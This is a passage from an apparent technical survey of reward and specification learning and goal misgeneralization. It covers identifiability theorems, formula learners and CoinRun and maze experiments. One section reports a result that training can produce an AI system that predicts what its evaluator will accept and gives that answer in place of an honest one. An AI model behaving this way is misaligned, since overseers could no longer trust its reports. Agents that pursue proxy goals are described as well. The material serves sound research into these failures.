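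All these conditions are linear in R, so the rewards that fit form a region with flat sides, called the version space for rewards. Zero satisfies every inequality, so this region always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, the counterpart of the formula "true". Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, use the zero reward to show why fitting the behavior is not enough, because it makes every demonstration optimal. An agent with this reward might act at random or repeat one action forever.

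Amin and Singh ask how much of the ambiguity would remain if the observer could watch the same agent in other environments. They call two rewards behaviorally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. Neither does adding the same amount c to every state's reward, since this raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ). Amin and Singh prove that, for non-constant rewards, these are the only changes that never affect behavior. Any non-constant reward can therefore be shifted and scaled to run from 0 to 1, and two such rewards are equivalent exactly when their rescaled versions match. For instance, (1, 2, 3, 4) rescales to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), so the two are equivalent.

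They call ambiguity over units, and over whether the reward is constant, representational. They call the rest experimental, because experiments in other environments can reduce it. A version of the coin example contains both kinds. It has four states: a blank square, a square with only the coin, a square with only the exit, and a square with both. In the first environment, the agent can stay on the blank square or move to the square with both, and it chooses to move. This shows only that the square with both is worth at least as much as the blank one. In the second environment, the agent can move to the coin or to the exit, and it chooses the coin. In both environments, the agent stays where it is after moving.

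| Reward | Blank | Coin only | Exit only | Both | Fits the first environment | Fits the second environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Exit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| Coin, in other units | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | yes | yes |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |

The second environment rules out the exit reward, so that ambiguity was experimental. No environment can separate the two versions of the coin reward, but none needs to, since they always lead to the same choices. The zero reward differs in substance from the coin reward, yet no environment can rule it out, because an agent with no preferences may do anything, including going to the coin every time. A method that always recognized such an agent would sometimes misjudge one that wanted the coin. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to identify the reward only when it isn't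 constant.

With that exception, they prove that an observer who can choose the transitions freely can identify the reward to within a tolerance ε, and that the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states. The observer can do this with a binary search. It first runs a knockout tournament to find the best and worst states. Then, for all the other states at once, it offers the agent a choice between each state and a lottery over the best and worst, with a discount low enough that only the next step matters. Each choice halves the possible range of that state's reward.

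Few observers have that much freedom, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can use only a fixed set of environments. They show that an observer who always picks the most informative environment does as well as possible, up to logarithmic factors. But if the coin and exit coincide in every available environment, no order of experiments will separate them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes a similar criticism of work in which a person and a machine cooperate in one environment. The person can help clarify the reward, but the ambiguity remains as long as there is only one task.

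The kind of data also matters, even when the amount is unlimited. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterize which rewards remain indistinguishable under several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories. They then examine whether the differences between these rewards matter for a given use. They describe both in terms of invariances, which are changes to the reward that don't affect the data or don't affect the task. Data are good enough for a task if every change that doesn't affect the data also doesn't affect the task.

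Suppose a demonstrator can reach any of three outcomes, a coin worth 1, lava worth 0, or an exit worth something in between. An optimal demonstrator always goes for the coin, so its behavior doesn't show whether the exit is better than lava. Comparing every pair of trajectories would show that, but not whether the exit is worth 0.9 or 0.1. The exact value doesn't matter if an agent only has to choose among outcomes that are certain, but it does if the agent has to choose between the exit and an even chance of the coin or lava. That gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should choose the exit if it is worth 0.9 and the gamble if the exit is worth 0.1.

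### Tasks with memory

A reward attached to states can't express a task such as "get the coin, then go to the exit" unless the state records whether the agent has already got the coin. A reward machine supplies this memory. It is a small automaton that changes state when propositions become true and gives rewards that depend on its own state. The machine for F c needs two states, "no coin yet" and "coin reached", with a reward for moving from the first to the second. Reward machines are thus closer to temporal formulas than ordinary rewards are, and there are recent proofs about when an observer can identify a reward machine.

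*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) assumes that the observer knows the agent's policy as a tree, which gives the probability of each action for each environment state and each finite sequence of propositions that can occur. The paper characterizes which reward machines no such tree can distinguish, then encodes the search for a machine that fits the tree as a satisfiability problem. If the observer knows the tree to a sufficient finite depth, the algorithm recovers the reward machine exactly, up to that equivalence. The required depth depends on the number of states in the environment and an upper bound on the number in the machine.

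This result is much better than Gold's because its assumptions are stronger. The bound on the machine's size rules out endless chains of ever larger machines. The data are also richer than a list of successes, since a full policy shows what the agent would do after every possible history, including those it would normally avoid. But the tree still covers only sequences that can occur, so if the coin always lies on the exit, the machines for F c and F e produce the same tree at any depth.

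The result also assumes that the observer knows which propositions hold in each state. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) drops this assumption, so the observer has to learn the labels along with the machine. It examines whether some finite depth of the policy is still enough to find a labeled machine that leads to the same optimal policy. This setting is closer to that of a neural agent, which doesn't come with a list of the features that matter to it. But the observer still needs a complete model of the environment and a limit on the size of the machine.

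### Trained agents and distinguishing levels

A designer who trains an agent already knows the intended goal and rewards the agent for achieving it. For two training objectives, Abdel Sadek and colleagues determine whether a high score in training ensures that the agent will also pursue that goal outside training.

Write V^R(π; θ) for the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal R, and V^R̃(π; θ) for its expected return under a proxy R̃. A level is non-distinguishing if

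argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ),

where argmax_π denotes the set of policies with the highest return. A level is C-distinguishing, for a constant C of at least zero, if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return for the intended goal. With C = 0, every level belongs to one group or the other. A larger C picks out levels where the proxy can do serious damage and leaves some milder cases in neither group. In the theorems, α and β are the shares of C-distinguishing levels in training and deployment, and all the other levels are non-distinguishing.

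The first theorem concerns the standard objective of maximizing average return over the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Because real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, they assume that it ends with some policy whose average return is within a small amount ε of the best. They prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best return for the intended goal.

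The proof builds this policy one level at a time. In each distinguishing level, it uses a policy that is best for the proxy but loses more than C on the intended goal, which exists by definition. In every other level, it uses any policy that is best for the proxy, which must also be best for the intended goal. A single policy can combine these choices because it observes which level it is in. In training, the combined policy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α, and hence at most ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

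Suppose α = ε = 0.01 and the return is 1 if the agent gets the coin and 0 otherwise. The coin is at the exit in 9,900 of 10,000 training levels and elsewhere in the other 100. An agent that always runs to the exit and stops there averages 0.99, while one that always gets the coin averages 1. The gap of 0.01 equals the slack, so training may stop with either agent. If the coin is away from the exit in every deployment level, the first agent averages 0 and the second still averages 1.

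The agent in this example may have evidence of its mistake. If it trains on 1,000 randomly drawn levels, with separated coins appearing at the same rate, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never meeting one. It will almost certainly have seen levels where running to the exit earns no reward, but correcting the mistake would raise its average return by only 0.01.

The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient for a bad policy to exist, but not necessary. If α is raised to 0.02 with the same slack, an agent that ignores the coin in half the separated levels is still near-optimal. More seriously, average return in training doesn't constrain behavior in levels that never occur in training, so a policy could get the coin in every separated level it trains on and ignore it in all the others.

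The second theorem replaces average return with regret, the best possible return in a level minus the policy's return there. Minimax regret training aims to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. In effect, an adversary chooses the levels, concentrating on those where the current policy's regret is highest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy is within ε of the minimax optimum, its return on the intended goal in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels.

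A policy that observes its level can be optimal in every level at once, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε also has regret of at most ε under every mix of levels, including the deployment mix. In the coin example, the agent that runs to the exit has a regret of 1 wherever the coin is separate from the exit. The adversary needs only one such level to expose it, even if that level would make up a negligible share of an ordinary training set. The proof never uses the proxy, so the designer doesn't have to guess what the proxy might be. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best under every possible shift must be within ε of the minimax optimum.

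Maximizing the worst-case return doesn't offer this protection. Suppose one level has its coin behind solid walls. Every policy earns 0 there, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0, and the objective gives the agent no reason to get the coin in any level. Regret in the walled level is also 0 for every policy, because none could have done better, so an adversary that maximizes regret will choose levels where the agent's choice makes a difference.

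The guarantee assumes that the deployment levels belong to the space from which the adversary chooses, and that the adversary finds the worst level. If it finds only approximately the worst, the bound loosens in proportion to its error. The adversaries in the team's maze experiments fall short of finding the worst level. If the agent can't see the whole level, there may be no single policy that is optimal everywhere, and the guarantee weakens by the smallest worst-case regret that any fixed policy can achieve.

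Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward correctly favors the intended goal in distinguishing levels, though they acknowledge that a designer's reward may be wrong in such unusual cases. This assumption provides information that the formula learner could get only from a teacher who labeled traces in the new level. A reward of 1 for getting the coin and skipping the exit is equivalent to labeling the behavior "coin only" with "yes". If the designer wrote the reward with only the combined square in mind, it may not specify what should happen when the coin and the exit are apart. Minimax regret would still help find levels where they are apart, but even a perfect adversary couldn't recover the intended goal from that reward.

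### When training can't separate two goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) reach a more general negative result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which studies honesty. They ask whether training can produce an AI system that reliably reports what it believes, including about matters its developers can't observe. They represent the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph of variables in which arrows show what affects what, with separate nodes for the agent's decisions and its utility. They model a change of environment as a change in the probabilities of some of these variables.

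A training environment is ambiguous between two goals, U and Ũ, if they have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. Friedl and colleagues say that Ũ substantially diverges from U if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U. They don't set a threshold for "very". An agent is robustly capable for a goal on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal for that goal under each of them. The agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is robustly capable for U in training but, on new distributions, is robustly capable for Ũ and does very badly on U.

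A general theorem applies when training might produce any agent that is robustly capable in training. If the environment is ambiguous between a goal U and a substantially divergent goal Ũ, such training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every distribution. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U in training, so training might produce it. It does very badly on U under the distribution where the goals diverge.

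This result is close to the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues with α and ε both set to zero. In both results, the bad agent pursues the proxy everywhere. The definitions differ slightly. Ambiguity requires the two sets of optimal policies to be identical, while a non-distinguishing level requires only that one set contain the other. A level in which the coin lies on the only path to the exit is therefore non-distinguishing but not ambiguous. Friedl and colleagues' proof would also work under the weaker condition, because it uses only the fact that policies optimal for Ũ are optimal for U.

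They apply the theorem to an agent that answers questions and earns reward when an evaluator judges an answer correct. In their example, the agent predicts whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer supplies the labels. If every training label is right, an agent that gives the true answer and an agent that gives the engineer's answer both earn full reward. Their answers differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the evaluator errs under some distribution outside training, and the training method does not favor one robustly capable agent over another, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator rather than answering honestly.

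The outcome is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Every robustly capable agent then simulates the evaluator, because doing so earns the most reward. In Shah and colleagues' terms, predictable mistakes are incorrect feedback, while flawless labels on easy cases are underspecified feedback, with which an honest agent is still possible. The theorem about predictable mistakes also requires that the best policy depend on how the world works, and that the agent's answers affect only its utility, not the facts it reports on.

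Friedl and colleagues also draw on work by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who proved under similar conditions that an agent that adapts well to every change in its environment must have learned a nearly correct causal model of that environment. Richens and Everitt take the agent's utility as given. Observers can therefore learn a great deal about what an agent knows about the world from its good performance under many changes, but may be unable to determine its goal from good performance in training alone.

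The "impossibility" in the title means that no training method that uses only behavior and is indifferent among capable agents can guarantee an honest one. Friedl and colleagues count a method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The theorem would therefore not apply to developers who knew that their method always favored honest agents, or who could train on the agent's internal beliefs as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, might provide feedback on those beliefs.

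### From possible to probable

These proofs show that a learner can end up with the wrong goal, but not how likely this is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization without modeling inductive bias. Their first theorem shows that the slack contains a bad policy as well as good ones, but it gives no reason to expect training to find one rather than another. Friedl and colleagues' indifference condition can also hold whether the bad agent is one outcome in two or one in a billion.

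Bayes' rule shows what is missing. For two goals, the odds after training are

P(coin | data) / P(exit | data) = [P(data | coin) / P(data | exit)] × [P(coin) / P(exit)].

If both goals predict the training behavior equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the odds after training equal the odds before it. The theorems do not determine these prior odds, which are another form of the selection rule.

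In the coin-and-exit example, the risk from the same demonstration depends heavily on the learner's selection rule. Suppose again that the intended goal is F c and that the coin now lies apart from the exit. A learner that chooses at random among the 12 goal meanings has a 7 in 12 chance of picking one that allows it to leave the coin behind. If it chooses at random among the 32 goal conjunctions, the chance is 3 in 4. A learner that takes the shortest formula other than "true" and breaks ties alphabetically never fails, but only because c comes before e. Anyone can calculate these risks because the selection rules are explicit. For a neural network, nobody knows the corresponding odds in advance, and estimating them takes experiments.

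## Experiments with learners that output a formula

Experiments on selection rules are easiest to interpret when the learner outputs a formula, because the experimenter can compare it clause by clause with the true formula they chose. Nobody can do this with the goal of a neural network. In most of these experiments, the learner finds the right formula or one close to it, but much of its success depends on what the experimenter gave it at the start.

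### A learned reward that leads into lava

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a grid of colored tiles. Yellow tiles recharge the agent, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry the agent off. In the full task, the agent has to reach a yellow tile without touching red, and if it has been in the water, it has to visit a brown tile before it recharges.

They begin with the reward learner mentioned earlier, whose agent went through lava after they removed a recharge tile. This test had no water or drying tiles, so the only task was to recharge without touching lava. They used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations while assuming as little else as possible about the demonstrator. The learner could base the reward on three features: whether the agent was on lava, on a recharge tile, or wet.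 They then removed the recharge tile at the top left of the grid and kept the learned reward and the discount factor of 0.69 the same. The agent could still reach another recharge tile safely, but a route through the lava now had a higher total discounted reward.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step on a recharge tile and −1 for stepping on lava, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by 0.69ᵗ. A direct route crosses lava at step 2 and reaches the recharge tile at step 4, so it is worth 0.69⁴/(1 − 0.69) − 0.69², or about 0.26. A safe route that reaches the tile at step 6 is worth about 0.35, so the agent takes it. If the safe route takes 10 steps, it is worth only about 0.08, and the agent goes through the lava. The penalty for lava is the same in both cases, but in the second the detour is too long to be worth taking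 to avoid it.

The original demonstrations show that avoiding lava is worth the detours the demonstrator took. They don't show whether it is worth a longer detour, and a reward with a much larger penalty would also have fit them. In Amin and Singh's terms, this ambiguity is experimental. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that a different discount factor would prevent the failure, but a person would have to find it by hand, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. They present the case as an illustration and don't measure how often such failures occur.

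### Scoring formulas against random actions

The experiment with the formula learner included the water and drying tiles again. It assumed that the robot already knew it had to recharge and avoid lava, and that a human operator then gave it five demonstrations to convey the rule about water. The candidate formulas came from a small grammar over the four colors, which could express the missing rule but also odd ones such as "the robot should be wet before entering lava". Removing the formulas that nothing could satisfy left 930 candidates.

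The learner found the correct formula: whenever the agent is on a recharge tile and has previously been in water, it has not touched water since its last visit to a drying tile. The search took about 95 seconds.

This result shows an advantage of strict conditions. An agent that has to satisfy "never touch lava" can't cross lava to shorten its route, even when a recharge tile is removed. The result doesn't show that the formula learner would have learned to avoid lava where the reward learner failed, because all 930 candidates already included that rule.

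The search uses the score that compares the demonstrator with an agent acting at random. The score comes from a model in which the demonstrator satisfies a candidate formula with probability p but otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. If random actions satisfy the formula with probability q, a trace that satisfies it is p/q times as likely as under random actions, and a trace that violates it is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. The score is the average logarithm of these ratios. If every demonstration satisfies the formula and q = 0.01, each is 100 times as likely as under random actions, and five together are 10 billion times as likely.

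The learner can choose a formula that doesn't fit every demonstration. Suppose one candidate fits all five demonstrations, but random actions also satisfy it half the time. Its score is about 0.7. A second candidate fits only four of the five, but random actions satisfy it only one time in 20. Its score is about 1.9, so the learner chooses it and treats the fifth demonstration as a mistake.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also prove a theorem that speeds up the search. If two formulas fit the same demonstrations and one is stricter, random actions satisfy the stricter one no more often, so its score is at least as high. The learner therefore works from the strictest formulas toward laxer ones. It calculates q only when a formula fits more demonstrations than every formula immediately stricter than it. It made 172 calculations, about 18% of the 930 needed to check every candidate.

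Like the strictest-formula rule, this score doesn't distinguish the coin from the exit in the level where they share a square, because F c and F e have the same q there. The formulas that mean "reach the square and avoid lava" in that level also tie, including those that become impossible to satisfy once the coin moves.

More demonstrations can help the learner infer that the task includes avoiding lava. Suppose random actions reach the square in 10% of episodes, and reach it without touching lava in 8%. Each demonstration that avoids lava favors including the lava clause by 1.25 to 1. Twenty such demonstrations favor it by about 87 to 1, but the odds between the coin and the exit are still even.

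The score is also weak when actions have uncertain results, because its model lets the demonstrator act as if it knew what would happen later. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replaced it with a causal version, in which the demonstrator can respond only to what has already happened. They compared the two on one trace of an agent that tried to reach a yellow tile without touching red but failed because wind blew it off course. The older score ranked the true task below "avoid red", "reach yellow" and even the trivial formula "true". The causal version made the true task more than three times as likely as any of these. A failed attempt can therefore still reveal what the demonstrator wanted if the learner accounts for the wind.

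They then applied the causal version to the full recharging task, using six unlabeled demonstrations. In one of them, the agent kept slipping and failed to dry off within the ten-step limit. For each formula, the table gives the natural logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrations' likelihood under that formula to their likelihood under random actions.

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| true | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
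| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task scores highest, and the runner-up omits the lava clause. The gap of 12 makes the demonstrations about 160,000 times as likely under the true task. Here the learner had to find evidence for avoiding lava, and the demonstrations provided strong evidence. The effect of the lava clause on the score depends on the other clauses in the formula. Adding it to "recharge" alone lowers the score from 5 to 4, whereas adding it to both of the other rules raises the score from 15 to 27.

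### A score that counts clauses

Shah and colleagues at MIT and Lockheed Martin, a different group from the DeepMind team, built a learner that returns a probability distribution over formulas instead of a single formula. Their formulas combine three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the agent must eventually complete, and rules that one subtask must come before another. The likelihood favors long formulas because it doubles with every extra clause in a formula that fits the demonstrations. The prior also favors long formulas because it includes each possible condition and each possible subtask with a probability of 0.8.

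The likelihood counts clauses because a formula with n clauses has 2ⁿ possible patterns of satisfied and violated clauses, and only one satisfies the whole formula. If all the patterns were equally likely, satisfying ten clauses by accident would be much less likely than satisfying one. But some clauses are very easy to satisfy. In a level without lava, adding G¬l doesn't change q, so the score based on random actions stays the same, whereas the clause-counting likelihood doubles with every demonstration.

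This likelihood favors the longest of the 64 formulas that fit the coin-and-exit demonstration. That formula, the conjunction of all six clauses, beats F c by 2⁵ = 32 to 1 after one demonstration and by about 34 million to 1 after five. No behavior can satisfy it when the coin moves. Shah and colleagues' template would prevent this outcome because it has no clause for being on both squares at once and doesn't allow two subtasks each to come before the other. The longest formula it allows would send the agent to both the coin and the exit, perhaps in an arbitrary order, and keep it out of lava. The agent would always get the coin but would also make an unnecessary trip to the exit.

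Shah and colleagues report more than 90% similarity between the learned and true formulas. They measure similarity as the number of clauses the two formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. A learned formula with all ten true clauses and one spurious clause would score 91%. Whether the spurious clause matters depends on the environment in which the agent has to use the formula.

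One of the experiments used 71 demonstrations in which six people set a dinner table. They had to keep their wrists away from a centerpiece and put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. Shah and colleagues tried two priors over orderings. With one, the true formula was always among the top five candidates. With the other, which favors longer chains of subtasks, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to go down before the spoon. Nobody had asked for that order, but people had followed it in all but four demonstrations. The data were the same, so the difference came from the prior.

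Shah and colleagues say that an extra ordering rule like this one restricts the task too much but doesn't cause incorrect behavior. That is true as long as the robot can still follow the rule. If the fork arrives late, a robot that must place it first may leave the table half set.

A third test used 24 simulated air-combat exercises, which an expert had marked as achieving or failing each of three objectives. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft. The learned formula included this limit, but also required that the friendly side shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters and that the strike aircraft release their weapons. Neither condition was part of the objective. Shah and colleagues explain that the learner included them because they often accompanied success. The mistake resembles learning a proxy goal, and it occurred even though the learner had examples of failure.

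The formula still predicted the expert's verdicts better than the recurrent neural networks that Shah and colleagues trained for comparison. On exercises held out from training, its F1 score for this objective (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.88, against 0.48 for the networks, which had learned to predict the most common outcome. Because the learner expressed its result as a list of conditions, the researchers could also see which conditions didn't belong.

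### Learning from routes not taken

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, by Glen Chou, Necmiye Ozay and Dmitry Berenson, uses the idea that a demonstrator who goes out of their way usually has a reason. The learner proposes the shortest formula that fits the demonstrations, then looks for a more efficient route that would also satisfy it. If it finds one, it assumes that the demonstrator avoided that route for a reason, so it adds the route to its examples as a failure and proposes another formula.

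This depends on how efficient the learner assumes the demonstrator is. In one experiment, Chou and colleagues allowed for demonstrations that cost up to 70% more than the best route. A demonstration that costs 17 units then counts against a formula only if the formula permits a route that costs less than 10.

One experiment used a simulated robot that had to fetch a mug, then visit a coffee machine, then reach a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From a demonstration on one floor plan, the learner inferred that the mug came before the coffee machine but not that the coffee machine came before the goal, because the required order was also the most efficient. The learner was then given an additional demonstration from another floor plan, where the robot had to double back to reach the coffee machine before the goal. It first proposed a formula that allowed any order, but rejected it because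 a more efficient route than the demonstrated one would have satisfied it. The second formula it proposed was correct.

In another test, two people's demonstrations taught a robot arm to press a faucet button, pick up a cup and deliver it to a customer without tilting it too far. Both demonstrations happened to pass through a region where the robot could have handed over the cup. "Visit this region" therefore fit the data, and a clause-counting likelihood would have favored including it four to one. The learner left it out because the search hadn't reached formulas large enough to include it, and because passing through the region hadn't made the route less efficient. But if the customer had wanted the robot to visit that region, the demonstrations would have looked the same, and the learner could have missed the requirement for the same reasons.

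*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach to demonstrators who make mistakes and to a much larger class of tasks. Its method, DISS, searches for a finite automaton. In the paper's example, an agent slips into the water, visits a drying tile and then heads for a recharge tile. The visit to the drying tile is surprising if the task is only to recharge and avoid lava, because a more direct route would have been better.

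DISS turns this surprise into a guess about labels. It starts with a candidate task, calculates how a competent but somewhat random agent would carry it out, and finds a point where the demonstrator did something unlikely. It then picks a route that leaves the demonstration at that point and reverses its label. In the example, it marks the direct route as a failure. Next it looks for a small automaton that agrees with all the labels guessed so far, and repeats the process. Among the automata it finds, it favors those with the lowest sum of description length and surprise of the demonstrations.

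In the first of two experiments, the learner started with the rules about lava and recharging and received one unfinished demonstration. It found a probable automaton, including the rule about drying off, in fewer than six iterations. In the second, it received two complete demonstrations and could choose any automaton over the four colors. It learned the drying rule again and also learned that entering lava meant failure. The demonstrations contained no labeled failures, so all the evidence against lava came from routes the demonstrators could have taken but didn't.

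The learned automata still differed from the true task on some sequences of tiles. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues attribute this largely to the grid and the 15-step limit on episodes, which made those sequences indistinguishable. They call it "a fundamental limitation of demonstrations". If two tasks lead to very similar behavior in an environment, as in the extreme case of the coin-and-exit level, a learner can't tell them apart without strong prior assumptions or other information. For example, it can't learn to avoid a color that doesn't appear in the environment.

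Their search also relies on prior assumptions. They removed plain white tiles from the traces and treated a run of the same color as one visit, which biases the learner away from automata that count steps. This bias is sensible in the recharging task, but it would make the right answer harder to find if the real task had a deadline.

### Acting on several formulas and asking for more labels

A learner with a distribution over formulas can consider several of them when it acts. Suppose it gives F c a probability of 60% and F e a probability of 40%, and the coin and the exit are now in different squares. If it acts on F c alone, it may stop at the coin, and it then has a 40% chance of failing the true task. Visiting both squares satisfies either goal but takes a longer route. But if the candidates also include "reach the coin before the exit" and "reach the exit before the coin", no route satisfies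 all of them, and the planner has to decide which failures would be worse.

Caution also depends on the learner remaining uncertain. After five demonstrations in the coin level, clause counting gives odds of 34 million to 1 in favor of the longest formula over F c, so a planner that used these odds would give F c almost no weight. Shah and colleagues also tested a likelihood that treats all fitting formulas equally, which leaves the prior odds between them unchanged. The distribution stayed broader, but it put more weight on simple formulas that explained little, and it was worse at recovering the full task. A likelihood that narrows down the candidates quickly is useful when the demonstrations are varied, but it makes the learner overconfident when they all repeat the same coincidence.

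A learner can also request labels for traces it hasn't seen. Roy and Huang's learner, for instance, requests labels for traces on which its candidates disagree. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) have a reinforcement learning agent find the answers itself. Their method builds on L*, a classic algorithm that learns an automaton by querying a teacher about whether a particular sequence belongs to the target and whether a proposed automaton is correct. In their version, the agent answers the first kind of query by trying to produce the sequence and observing the reward. It tests a proposed automaton by acting on it and looking for a reward that the automaton didn't predict.

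In a simulated office and a world based on Minecraft, this method reached an optimal policy at least 88.8% faster than the three comparison methods, and in some tasks the others never reached one. But the agent can answer only questions about sequences that its environment allows, so it couldn't determine whether the goal was the coin or the exit in the original level. A human teacher could use a description or a drawing to judge a trace that reaches only the coin, so nobody would have to build a new level.

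### Recordings with errors

In practice, a learner may also receive faulty traces. Fahim and colleagues corrupted examples of success and failure in their 2026 experiments. Their learner allowed for up to a set number of wrong entries in each trace and searched for the shortest formula that fit at least one possible correction of each trace. It was also allowed to misclassify up to a set share of the examples.

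In the main example from Fahim and colleagues, the true rule is that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four tests with different errors, the learner returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the relationship and omits the temperature condition. They count this as a partial success because it captures a lasting link between occupancy and cooling that one of the comparison methods missed completely. However, it would be a poor substitute as an instruction, because a controller could obey it by never turning the air conditioning on, even in a hot room full of people.

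The preference for short formulas may have contributed. The learned rule has four distinct subformulas and the true one has seven, and the learner could misclassify up to a quarter of the examples. Fahim and colleagues ran six further tests with common types of formula and report that their method recovered part of the temporal structure in five. None of the learned formulas is equivalent to the true one. For example, the method returned "x₀ is true at the first step" when the true formula was "x₀ is eventually true".

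### What the learners had from the start

The success of these learners depended partly on information that did not come from the demonstrations.

| Experiment | Examples | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Missing water rule, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | 5 demonstrations | Tile colors, a model of the grid, and the rules about lava and recharging |
| Full recharging task, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia | 6 demonstrations | Tile colors, a model of the grid, and eight candidates built from the true task's three clauses |
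| Dinner table, Shah and colleagues | 71 demonstrations | Propositions for the eight pieces and the centerpiece, which pieces each meal needed, and the three kinds of clause |
| Robot arm, Chou and colleagues | 2 demonstrations | Approximate regions for the propositions, operators for "before" and "after", and a limit on inefficiency |
| Windy grid, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | 1 or 2 demonstrations | Tile colors, a model of the grid, and in the first experiment the rules about lava and recharging |
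| Air conditioner, Fahim and colleagues | Labeled successes and failures | The three propositions, a requirement that the formula mention certain ones, and a limit on recording errors |

In each experiment, the learner could express the true formula. Shah and colleagues, for example, ensured this in one of their simulated navigation tasks by leaving out a prior that allowed only a single fixed order of subtasks, because the true task didn't have one. They could make that choice only because they knew the true task. Chou and colleagues assume the same condition in their completeness proofs. These experiments therefore show how well a learner can find the true formula among those it can express, but not what happens when it can't express the true one.

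The supplied propositions can also hide an ambiguity. If the list for the coin level had included c but not e, F e would not have been a candidate formula, and the learner would not have been uncertain between the coin and the exit, even though the demonstration was the same. If the list had included e but not c, the learner would have been just as certain of the wrong goal.

Chou and colleagues relax this assumption by having their learner infer where some propositions are true, although it is still given the number of propositions and the kind of shape their regions have. In one test, a simulated drone had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. The learner swapped the labels of the building and one of the regions when it had one demonstration, but labeled them correctly when it had two.

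## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents

Experimenters study which goal a neural agent has learned by guessing a proxy goal, building levels in which the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior, and watching what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization this way. They used modified games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with automatically generated levels.

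### Coins, cheese and keys

Their game-playing agents saw only the pixels on the screen and learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Unless otherwise stated, the agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward, and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. In the test levels, Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place that the agent could reach, and the agent usually ran past it to the right end.

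Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, and larger shares helped more. Even agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed it less often than the rate calculated for an agent that couldn't see it, so they may not have ignored it completely.

Running to the end is itself ambiguous, because the agent could be heading for the wall or just moving right. In a test where the agent could pass through the end wall, it reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. PPO also trains a critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward. The critic's predictions peaked just before the wall and, across 950 images, barely depended on whether a coin was visible. The critic and the part of the network that chose actions had therefore learned different proxies. The formula F *end* can't express this difference,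 because it permits anything once the agent has reached the end.

In the maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner in training, the mouse also went to that corner in the test levels, wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position in training within a region around the corner, from size 1 to size 16. The mouse did better in the tests as the region grew, but it kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. This surprised them, because going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese in training.

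A second maze experiment replaced the cheese with a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. The test levels contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar color and the familiar shape. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Nothing in training indicated whether color or shape mattered. According to Langosco and colleagues, this is goal misgeneralization if the designer meant the agent to collect lines. It would be correct behavior if the designer wanted yellow things.

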